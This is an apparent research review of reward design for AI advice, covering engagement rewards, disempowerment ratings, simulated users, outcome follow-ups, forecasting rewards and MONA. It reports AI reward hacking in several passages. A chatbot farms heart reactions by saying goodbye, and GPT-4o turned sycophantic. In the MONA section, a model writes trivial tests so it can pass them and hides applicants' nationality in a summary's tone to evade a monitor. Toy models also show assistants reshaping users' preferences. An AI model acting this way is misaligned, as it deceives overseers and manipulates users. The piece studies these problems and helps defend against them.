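The researchers then trained the chatbot to earn hearts from users, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28% more hearts, or roughly 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it ended about half as many replies with a question. Because users often leave a heart when a conversation ends, it also used the word "bye" more, in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%. In a few cases it said goodbye at every turn to people who had not finished talking.

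The live results concern people's reactions, so they don't show whether more people came back or whether anyone who asked about a relationship was better off. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. A developer who used it alone to approve advice would mostly learn how cheerful the advice sounded. Han and colleagues recommend combining it with separate checks of facts and safety.

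AI judges may be a poor substitute even for users' immediate behaviour. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that language models associate with popular answers with actual engagement on online platforms. The models' preferences were consistent with each other but did not necessarily match what people engaged with, and may have given too much weight to explicit logical structure.

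### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's January 2026 study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, looks for possible harm instead of engagement. Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give the person a false idea of how well they would suit other roles, lead them to put a job title above the creative work they care about more, or write a cover letter that hides their real motives.

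A transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, so Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could distort, for example, the person's values or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the second model's grades were within one level of a human's.

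The conversations came from one week in December 2025. Severe potential was rare, but moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

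| What Claude might distort | Severe potential, December 2025 | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The last column is weak evidence that people change their minds once they learn how things turned out. Some users had sent messages Claude wrote for them and came back to say they regretted it. The researchers often identified these conversations because the user expressed regret, and people who say they regret taking advice will naturally rate it badly. Users who seem to have adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings, perhaps because they never found out the beliefs were false.

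The above-average ratings are easier to interpret, though they do not prove that users prefer being misled. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people choose which conversations to rate. Users may also have given high ratings out of gratitude for help with a serious personal problem. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't only a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

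### A preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless

Companies don't usually train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a reply might support disempowerment, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a second Claude model judged which supported disempowerment. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to see which replies the preference model favoured.

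Choosing from more replies did not much change the share that supported disempowerment. This is better than the users' ratings might suggest, since a preference model that had learned users' preferences could have raised the share. But the preference model also gave little protection. If half the replies to a prompt supported disempowerment, a model that always avoided them would almost certainly find an alternative among 32 replies, while one that ignored disempowerment would still pick a disempowering reply half the time.

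Such replies are hard to judge. In one example, a tired and hungry user with a report due asks Claude to decide what to do next. Both replies say to eat first. The preference model gave 0.84 to the reply that simply issued instructions and −0.14 to the one that handed the decision back to the user. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of raters would prefer the instructions. The grader counted the instructions as disempowering, but they may be what a person in that state needs.

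Another user has second thoughts about sending a roommate a message about late payments. The reply that scored 1.03 says to send it and promises that "you'll feel relieved". A more tentative reply scored 0.63. The promise may be false, since we don't know how the roommate would react, but it could easily have raised the reply's score.

Sharma and colleagues picked these examples because the preference model favoured the disempowering reply, so they are not typical. The 360 conversations are also artificial, and the grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that seemed equivalent. The test shows that training a preference model on broad principles does not reliably remove this kind of reply, but it did not measure how often the replies would have hurt anyone.

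### The missing comparison

Very little published evidence links reward scores to outcomes. No public study appears to have scored individual pieces of advice with a reward model and then checked whether people who received higher-scoring advice fared better. Meta measured heart reactions, and Anthropic mostly measured the potential for harm. The trials of AI advice measured moods, decisions and profits, but did not report reward scores. Companies may have compared reward scores with outcomes without publishing the results.

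The trial by Luettgau and colleagues produced both conversations and later measurements of well-being, so someone could score the transcripts with a reward model and check whether the scores predict well-being. But confounding would make the result hard to interpret, since an easy problem could raise both the reward score and later well-being.

A fairer test would have the model write two answers to each user's question, show the user either the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring one at random, and follow up later. Detecting a small improvement would again take thousands of replies to the follow-up. The answers should come from a policy that has already trained on the reward model because, as with the ten answers about the job, a reward model can score most advice accurately and still misscore the answers that training has taught the policy to give.

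## Ways to train on later or better-informed judgments

When a reward model misscores the advice a policy has learned to give, developers need to train it on judgments based on better evidence. The easiest way is to give raters more information before they judge. Developers can also delay the judgment until the conversation has ended, the user has acted on the advice, or a public record shows whether a prediction came true.

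### Better information when the rater judges

For the question about the job, the developer could give the rater the company's accounts, typical pay for the role and figures on how often small companies fail. A second AI model could write a critique of each answer, listing claims that look unsupported for the rater to check. The rater still picks an answer, and the rest of the training stays the same.

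Giving raters more information can work as well as waiting when the facts already exist. In Liang and colleagues' online shop, a rater with the product table would have seen that nothing supported the chatbot's claim about 8K resolution. But a critique meant to inform the rater can mislead. If the critic lists three small faults in answer B and overlooks an invented fact in answer A, a rater who trusts the critique may choose A more confidently than before.

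Experts can also write down in advance what a good answer should contain. Suppose a careers adviser writes a rubric for the job question. An answer earns 5 points for asking about savings and dependants, 3 for explaining how to check the company's finances and 2 for suggesting that the user negotiate. It loses 4 for promising that the move will work out. If answer A suggests negotiating and promises success, it scores −2 out of 10. If answer B asks about savings and dependants and explains the checks, it scores 8. An AI judge can apply the rubric to every answer the policy writes, and the developer can use the score as the reward.

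HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers to health questions in this way, using criteria written by physicians. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), more than 90 physicians from over 30 countries also helped the company build rubrics for evaluating long, complex conversations.

A good rubric score is still a judgment of the text. The advice that led a Kenyan milk seller to try yoghurt, for example, would have met most sensible criteria. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that each come with a checklist of about 11 items. They note that models' WildBench scores account for 94% of the variation in their ratings from Chatbot Arena voters. A checklist can therefore predict very well which responses people will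 approve of when they read them, but a developer worried about outcomes wants to improve on that judgment.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A clarifying question looks unhelpful to a rater who sees nothing after it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, addressed this by rewarding a reply for where the conversation goes next. Their method needs the conversation so far, a goal that the user has not fully stated, a reference solution, and a language model that plays the user. After each candidate reply $m$, the simulated user and the assistant carry on for a few more turns. The reward is the average score of the whole conversation over several such continuations:

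$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, \text{future turns} \mid \text{goal})\big]$$

The conversation's score $R^*$ is task success plus an AI judge's rating of how engaging the exchange was, minus a penalty for length.

In one case, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply gave code that assumed the user wanted everything in lower case and common words removed. The other asked about such details first. An AI judge rated the code as more helpful. Both replies scored zero for task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward included the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the simulated user's answer led to a correct program.

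Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, including DPO and PPO. The table compares a DPO version with the original model prompted to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Told to ask questions | Trained to look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to a target text | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, programs that passed their tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |
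| Documents, AI judge's rating of interactivity | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report the first three gains as an average improvement of 18.5%, a relative figure that amounts to two to four points on each task. The jump in interactivity is less surprising, because the reward included an AI judge's rating of much the same quality. Looking ahead did matter in itself, since on the document task the same mix of task success, engagement and length worked less well when the reward covered only the immediate reply.

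In a separate study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the assistants. Of those who used the CollabLLM version, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% for the original model, and they finished about 10% faster. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given. On an outside test, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also did so unnecessarily on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%.

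The method depends on how well the simulated user resembles real ones. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulator they were trained with. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. Another started from the same model but was fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Two AI judges scored each conversation with access to a summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant did not see.

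Practising with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 in further conversations with that model. In a study where 283 participants compared replies side by side over at least five turns, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is close to chance. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

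The result from Suh and colleagues is a good reason to doubt any improvement that a developer has measured only with the simulator used in training. CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, but this result doesn't overturn its findings, because Suh and colleagues trained a smaller assistant, used a different reward and asked people to compare replies directly.

Looking ahead would help with the job question if the simulated user mentioned, two turns later, that a baby was due in March. Answer A would then lose reward for not having asked. But the simulation stops when the conversation does. The people who tested both methods also gave their opinions during or just after the conversation, and nobody checked whether the personal statements got anyone a place on a course.

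### Asking users again after they have acted

Users sometimes reveal in a later message that an earlier answer failed. *Feedback by Design*, by Sharma and colleagues, describes two projects that use such messages. WildFeedback finds criticism and stated preferences in ChatGPT conversations and turns them into preference data. Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction separates follow-up messages that correct an answer from those that start a new task. For example, if a user objects that an answer ignored their savings and the model then writes a better one, the developer can train on the second answer as the preferred one.

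Users give little feedback during conversations. WildFeedback found feedback in 38,992 of about a million conversations, just under 4%, and much of it was as brief as "wrong". Silence is also hard to interpret, because a user who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. Most feedback also arrives before the user has acted on any advice.

Anderson and colleagues propose follow-up surveys, sent days or weeks later, that ask users who have opted in how things turned out. They would first use the responses to evaluate models, and would train on them only after checking that the responses are a valid measure. They suggest measuring general well-being with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and also asking about the particular decision.

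The most direct way to train on the replies is to compare whole histories and prefer those that end with less regret, but Anderson and colleagues rank this as the most expensive option. A cheaper option is to train a second model, called a value model, to predict the final report from a partial conversation. The developer can then reward each of the assistant's replies by how much it changes the prediction.

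Suppose that a user eventually rates their situation 6 out of 10, and that the value model predicted 5.0 at the start, 5.8 after the assistant's first reply and the user's response, and 5.2 after the second. The rewards are

$$(5.8 - 5.0) + (5.2 - 5.8) + (6 - 5.2) = 0.8 - 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.0$$

The intermediate predictions cancel, so the credits always add up to the final report minus the starting prediction. This method, called potential-based shaping, gives earlier feedback on each reply without changing which policy is best overall. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, it only helps assign credit, and someone still has to decide what the final report should measure. Individual credits can also be undeserved. If a user mentions large savings, the prediction rises although the assistant did nothing to improve their finances. With an accurate value model, these errors average out over many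 conversations, because other users reveal that they have no savings and the prediction falls.

Anderson and colleagues propose this without testing it. In Liang and colleagues' study, 200 shoppers rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, which is the best sign that a second rating could help. Luck, missing replies and a long delay, which were not problems in that study, would complicate a survey about a job.

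Follow-ups also raise a privacy objection, because a company that trains on how users' lives turn out has a reason to collect more information about them. Anderson and colleagues take this seriously, and answer that companies should collect as little as possible, and only from people who agree. They add that not following up is also a choice, since companies already optimise for signals such as engagement, which may affect people's lives without anyone checking.

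### Rewards from events that resolve

Predictions about public events can be checked without surveying anyone. Researchers have trained language models on thousands of questions, such as whether a candidate will win an election, rewarding each forecast according to what happened.

The usual reward is based on the Brier score. If the model gives an event probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is $(p-y)^2$. When the event's real probability is $q$, the average penalty is

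$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term is unavoidable, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. For an event with a 60% chance, an honest forecast of 60% has an average penalty of 0.24, while a confident forecast of 95% averages 0.36. This reward therefore favours the 60% forecast, even though a reader might find the 95% forecast more impressive.

Models can be trained on later outcomes without a wait by using past events whose results are known. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) froze a collection of news articles at a past date, generated questions about what would happen next and hid everything published later. A separate language model looked up the results. The policy made four forecasts for each question, and training favoured those that scored better than the average of the four. The events took days or weeks to resolve, but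 the researchers had all the results before training began.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had earlier trained a model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let the model search for evidence during training, using filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. In the table, calibration error is the typical gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. The projects used different questions, so Brier scores can be compared only within a row.

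| Project | Calibration error before training | Calibration error after | Brier score after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.190 | Betting market, 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.179 | Untrained model seven times larger, 0.211 |
| Afifi and colleagues (2026) | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.256 |

Calibration improved in all three, but accuracy varied. Afifi and colleagues report that their small model beat every leading model they tested. Yet answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better than any of these models. The test was made hard by leaving out questions that the market priced as nearly settled, but the market still did better, scoring 0.189.

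Good research seems to matter as much as the reward. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, training on about 10,000 questions raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models tested. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. Without research and tools from Mantic, a forecasting company, the gain was about 3 points instead of 7.

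Details of the training can undo the benefits of a good scoring rule. GRPO, a common algorithm, divides the rewards for each question by their spread. With two attempts at a question, the better one always counts as +1 and the worse as −1, however large or small the difference. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one attempt says 100% while the other says 90%. The 90% forecast has the lower average Brier penalty, 0.09 against 0.10. But the 100% forecast scores slightly better nine times out of ten, so its average score after the division is +0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

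In the 2025 experiments, 39.3% of forecasts under standard GRPO were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division reduced the share to 7.9%. The model trained without it sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese in its explanations, so the researchers added penalties for unreadable text.

Models can also learn to avoid committing to an answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), models had to name an outcome and state their confidence in it. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because a correct guess made with low confidence received very little reward. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced that share to about 4%. An adviser trained only for calibration might similarly learn to admit uncertainty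 and give the user nothing to act on.

### From forecasting to personal advice

AI systems are now very good at this kind of forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Not all of these systems got their skill from outcome training, but their results make it more plausible that a model could usefully forecast parts of a personal decision.

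Suppose the new job is worth 1 point to the user if the company survives the next two years and −3 if it fails. Taking it is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is above 75%. If the real chance is 60% but the assistant says 90%, a user who takes the job expects to gain 0.6 points but loses 0.6 on average. For many companies of this kind, public records will eventually show whether they survived, so a developer could train a model to make this forecast without surveying users.

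The method is powerful in large part because an election result is the same whatever the model predicts, so one result can score a hundred different forecasts. With advice, what happens to the user depends on which answer they received and followed, so their report can score only that answer.

Advice also requires conditional forecasts. A user deciding whether to resign wants to know how things will go if they resign and if they stay. After talking to researchers in the field, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Training on resolved events can check only the forecast whose condition occurred.

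Some benefits of forecasting training may still carry over to advice. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that this training also reduced a model's false answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A habit of matching confidence to evidence would be valuable in any adviser, particularly since some raters penalise expressing uncertainty. But the forecasting reward measures only the probability, not whether the model explained the risks clearly or understood what the user cares about.

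Simulated hindsight and CollabLLM need no real outcomes, but their simulators' errors carry over into their rewards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative, too similar in style and more uniformly positive in their feedback than the people. Such errors did limited damage in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, but they would matter much more in a simulation of someone's first year in a job. Forecasting rewards and user follow-ups avoid these errors because they require real outcomes, though follow-ups are subject to missing replies and confounding. Rubrics and assisted ratings need neither outcomes nor a simulator, but they reproduce any mistaken beliefs the experts or critics hold about what works.

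### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

OpenAI published a statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for in August 2025, about three months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly and treats this as a sign of usefulness, though rewarding return visits would have its own risks.

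OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback and is developing better measures of whether answers are useful later, not just whether users liked them at the time. It does not say what those measures are or whether they serve as rewards in training. It does say that if a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. By that standard, answer B is the better reply to the job question, even if a rater would prefer a different one.

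Anthropic's approach relies more on a written description of good character, which it uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, to avoid flattery, and to encourage only the reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may be better off with less help.

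In the same document, Askell and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake. They write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about a choice but should not moralise or impose its own idea of what is good for someone. They suggest that Claude draw on what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life, for example that honesty shows care and flattery is corrosive.

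Endorsement on reflection is close to a hindsight judgment, except that the model has to predict it. A judge that applies this standard to the job question could prefer an honest answer to a flattering one, which would be an improvement, but it would still know nothing about the company's future. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. Its study of disempowerment also found that a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness gave little protection against replies that took decisions away from users.

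### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues want companies to go further and offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant would stay as it is.

In the new mode, the user would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them when it matters. A coach that disagreed would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. The assistant would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It might point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

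Until outcome data are available, Anderson and colleagues suggest rewarding behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view or tolerate uncertainty. An AI judge or a person can score this behaviour from a single reply, which makes it the cheapest of their proposed signals to collect. Researchers would still have to confirm that the behaviour leads to better outcomes.

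They also doubt that companies could get the same result by changing the product and leaving the training alone, because a model trained for approval would keep working against its instructions. The experiment in a Turkish high school offers some evidence against this, since new instructions alone largely removed the harm there. But an instruction to hold back an answer may be easier to follow than one to disagree with a user who wants support.

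The most serious objection is that such a mode would be paternalistic. A company would decide what is good for people and train a persuasive system to steer them towards it. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to switch it off. They concede that this does not remove the problem, because defaults, labels and interface design also influence what people choose, and they want auditors to examine those too.

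This protects users who find that they dislike being challenged, but it does less to settle what the mode should aim for. A demanding new job might make someone's life more meaningful but less satisfying from day to day, so the company has to decide how much weight to give meaning and satisfaction before it can train on either. Anderson and colleagues would let the weights vary with the user's chosen role, but choosing "coach" doesn't show how much security a user would give up for more meaningful work.

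## Why longer-horizon rewards carry their own risks

A survey sent a year after the job question gives the developer evidence that raters didn't have when they judged the answer. But the assistant may have talked to the user many times during that year, and those conversations can change what the user wants as well as what happens to them. Training a policy on the user's later state rewards anything that improves that state or the user's report of it. Good advice can do this, but so can making the user dependent on the assistant, lowering their expectations or changing their preferences.

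These changes usually take time, and a reward given as soon as the user has read an answer cannot reinforce an effect that takes months to appear. This is the main argument for keeping the horizon short.

### Teaching a user to want less

Suppose the user rates jobs from 0 to 10. They want a job of quality 9 and have one of quality 5. Their reported satisfaction is 10 minus the gap between the two, so it starts at 6. If a job is better than they wanted, the gap is 0.

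Over the next few months, the assistant has time to do one of two things. It can help the user look for a better job, with a 50% chance of finding one of quality 7. Or it can gradually persuade them that work is never fulfilling and that it is childish to expect more, until they want only a job of quality 5.5.

| Assistant's approach | Average satisfaction reported | Judged by original wants | Judged by lowered wants |
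|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the search | 7 | 7 | 9.75 |
| Persuades the user to want less | 9.5 | 6 | 9.5 |

Helping users search is better by both their old standard and the new one. Users who were talked out of searching still report higher satisfaction, because they judge by the new standard while users who searched judge by the old one. Randomly assigning users to the two approaches would not correct this, because even a large trial would accurately show that persuasion raises reported satisfaction.

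Wanting less is sometimes good for people. Someone who measures their career against a famous sibling's may be happier if they stop, and a good friend might encourage them to. But the satisfaction score doesn't distinguish this healthy change in perspective from a loss of hope.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a general form. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation $s$ and the person:

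$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first expression gives the probability of the next situation and cognitive state after action $a_t$. The second is the reward as a person in state $\theta$ would judge it, so the same event can have several rewards.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob would object at first, so the first showing scores −100. Once he believes, he values each further showing at 100. If the system adds up Bob's judgments as he makes them over $H$ steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns

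$$-100 + 100\,(H-1)$$

Doing nothing scores 0. Influencing Bob loses 100 points over a horizon of one step, scores 0 over two, and gains points over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for permanent changes in preferences. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, the change always increases total reward over a long enough horizon, however much the person would object beforehand.

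A longer horizon can also remove bad incentives. Clickbait gets a click now but loses users' trust in the site later, so only a system that ignores the later loss will select it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Changing the horizon therefore reduces some kinds of influence and increases others.

A developer might instead decide explicitly whose preferences to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices and find a flaw in each.

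| Preferences used to judge what happens | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown, or make their later life miserable |
| Those they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve their preferences, and can still reward harmful influence |
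| The person's at each moment, with the AI barred from altering how they change | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, counting only the immediate reward | Misses delayed harm and limits what the AI can achieve |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every set they could come to have, with none worse off than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

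A system that serves a person's original preferences gains nothing by replacing them, but it can keep pursuing a goal the person no longer wants. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he succeeds. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that.

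The follow-up survey about the job relies on the person's preferences at the end, which Carroll and colleagues consider even more open to influence than judgments made along the way. They see ordinary RLHF as similar, although they classify it under immediate reward, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. A short horizon limits the time available for influence, but an answer can still flatter its rater.

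These are toy examples with invented rewards, so they show that the incentives can exist but don't establish how strong they are in practice. The analysis also assumes that developers know people's preferences and how those preferences change, which makes the problem easier than it is. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive solution exists, but they point out that people help each other acceptably without one.

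### Rewards for coming back

Companies already collect large amounts of data on one longer-term result, whether users return. This data can cover the weeks after an answer, but it measures the company's success more directly than the user's. Someone who has decided whether to take a job has less reason to come back than someone whose assistant keeps raising new worries.

An early experiment shows how easily developers can raise retention. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on the app's conversations. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept a reply without asking for another, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot, built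 on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, wrote four replies each time and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

Separate groups of new users each used one of these systems, or a chatbot with no reward model, for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to that chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
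| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 in every 1,000 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last system would have kept about 130. The system that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so conversation length and retention are different targets. The reward models were trained on immediate reactions, and only the evaluation covered a month. But a company that keeps whichever reward model retains the most users is still selecting for long-term retention.

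Irvine and colleagues assumed that people return to a chatbot they enjoy, and did not measure whether users were happier, lonelier or better informed. The assumption is reasonable for entertainment, but enjoying a chatbot is weak evidence that its advice was good.

Recommender systems now pursue retention more directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal policy for recommending Pins, the posts on Pinterest, as the one that maximises user retention. Because retention is hard to train on, the method instead uses a reward based on the chain of related Pins that a user goes on to explore, which the paper calls a "rabbit hole".

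For AI assistants, the best later evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that in live tests of several candidate versions, users preferred the replies of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released HH as the April update and then withdrew it.

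In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside experts, safer. By October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This was a business target, and nothing in the reporting shows that OpenAI used it as a training reward. Even without such a reward, a company can select for retention by choosing which trained version to release.

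OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to keep subscribing. It also says that less time spent in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both can be true of a tool that fixes code or explains a lab result. But return visits can also rise with a version that the company later considers harmful, as happened with HH.

However, the test of HH covered only early behaviour. Users might have tired of the flattery, as they tire of clickbait, and a longer trial would then have counted against HH. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which could detect flattery that wears off but would not detect that a user has come to depend on it.

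### Judging the action instead of its results

Another approach lets a rater think about the future but never rewards the policy for how the future turns out. Paul Christiano proposed one version, "approval-directed agents", in 2014. Such an agent takes the action that a rater, usually called an overseer, would rate highest after considering it at length. A chess program built this way would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when it could find better ones. The benefit is that it has no incentive to pursue a plan whose merits the overseer cannot see.

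Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, $r^I$, and the overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects, $r^A$:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

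The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward if its tests were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and further reward based on how many of them its program passed.

Suppose that a model earns 1 point for writing tests, whether thorough or trivial, and that its program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 1.6 points and the trivial ones with 2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 1 point, so the model gains nothing by writing easier tests.

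With ordinary training, the model scored well on the tests it wrote but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, which used the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the good ones.

In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a teacher's finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh, and warned about the same figures when she was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

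These language-model experiments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, in settings designed to encourage cheating. A third experiment used a small grid world, where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. Training over a longer horizon made this cheating more likely. But when the approval was inaccurate, a purely short-sighted agent could fail at the task, and an intermediate horizon worked better.

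An AI trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They proposed MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, whose capacity for harm they considered limited.

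### What approval costs in advice

A reply to the job question is a single step, and ordinary RLHF already rewards it by a rater's approval, so MONA leaves the original problem in place. The rater's approval is a foresight value, and a model can raise it by making the new company sound safe. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not cure sycophancy and that a policy still gains by misleading whoever approves its actions.

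The method would help more over months of conversation. In the example of the user who learns to want less, no reply would earn credit for making the user easier to please later. An evaluator would have to approve each discouraging remark on its own merits. Ideally, the evaluator would be someone other than the user, because the assistant has been changing the user's standards. The evaluator could still approve a discouraging remark if it were kindly worded.

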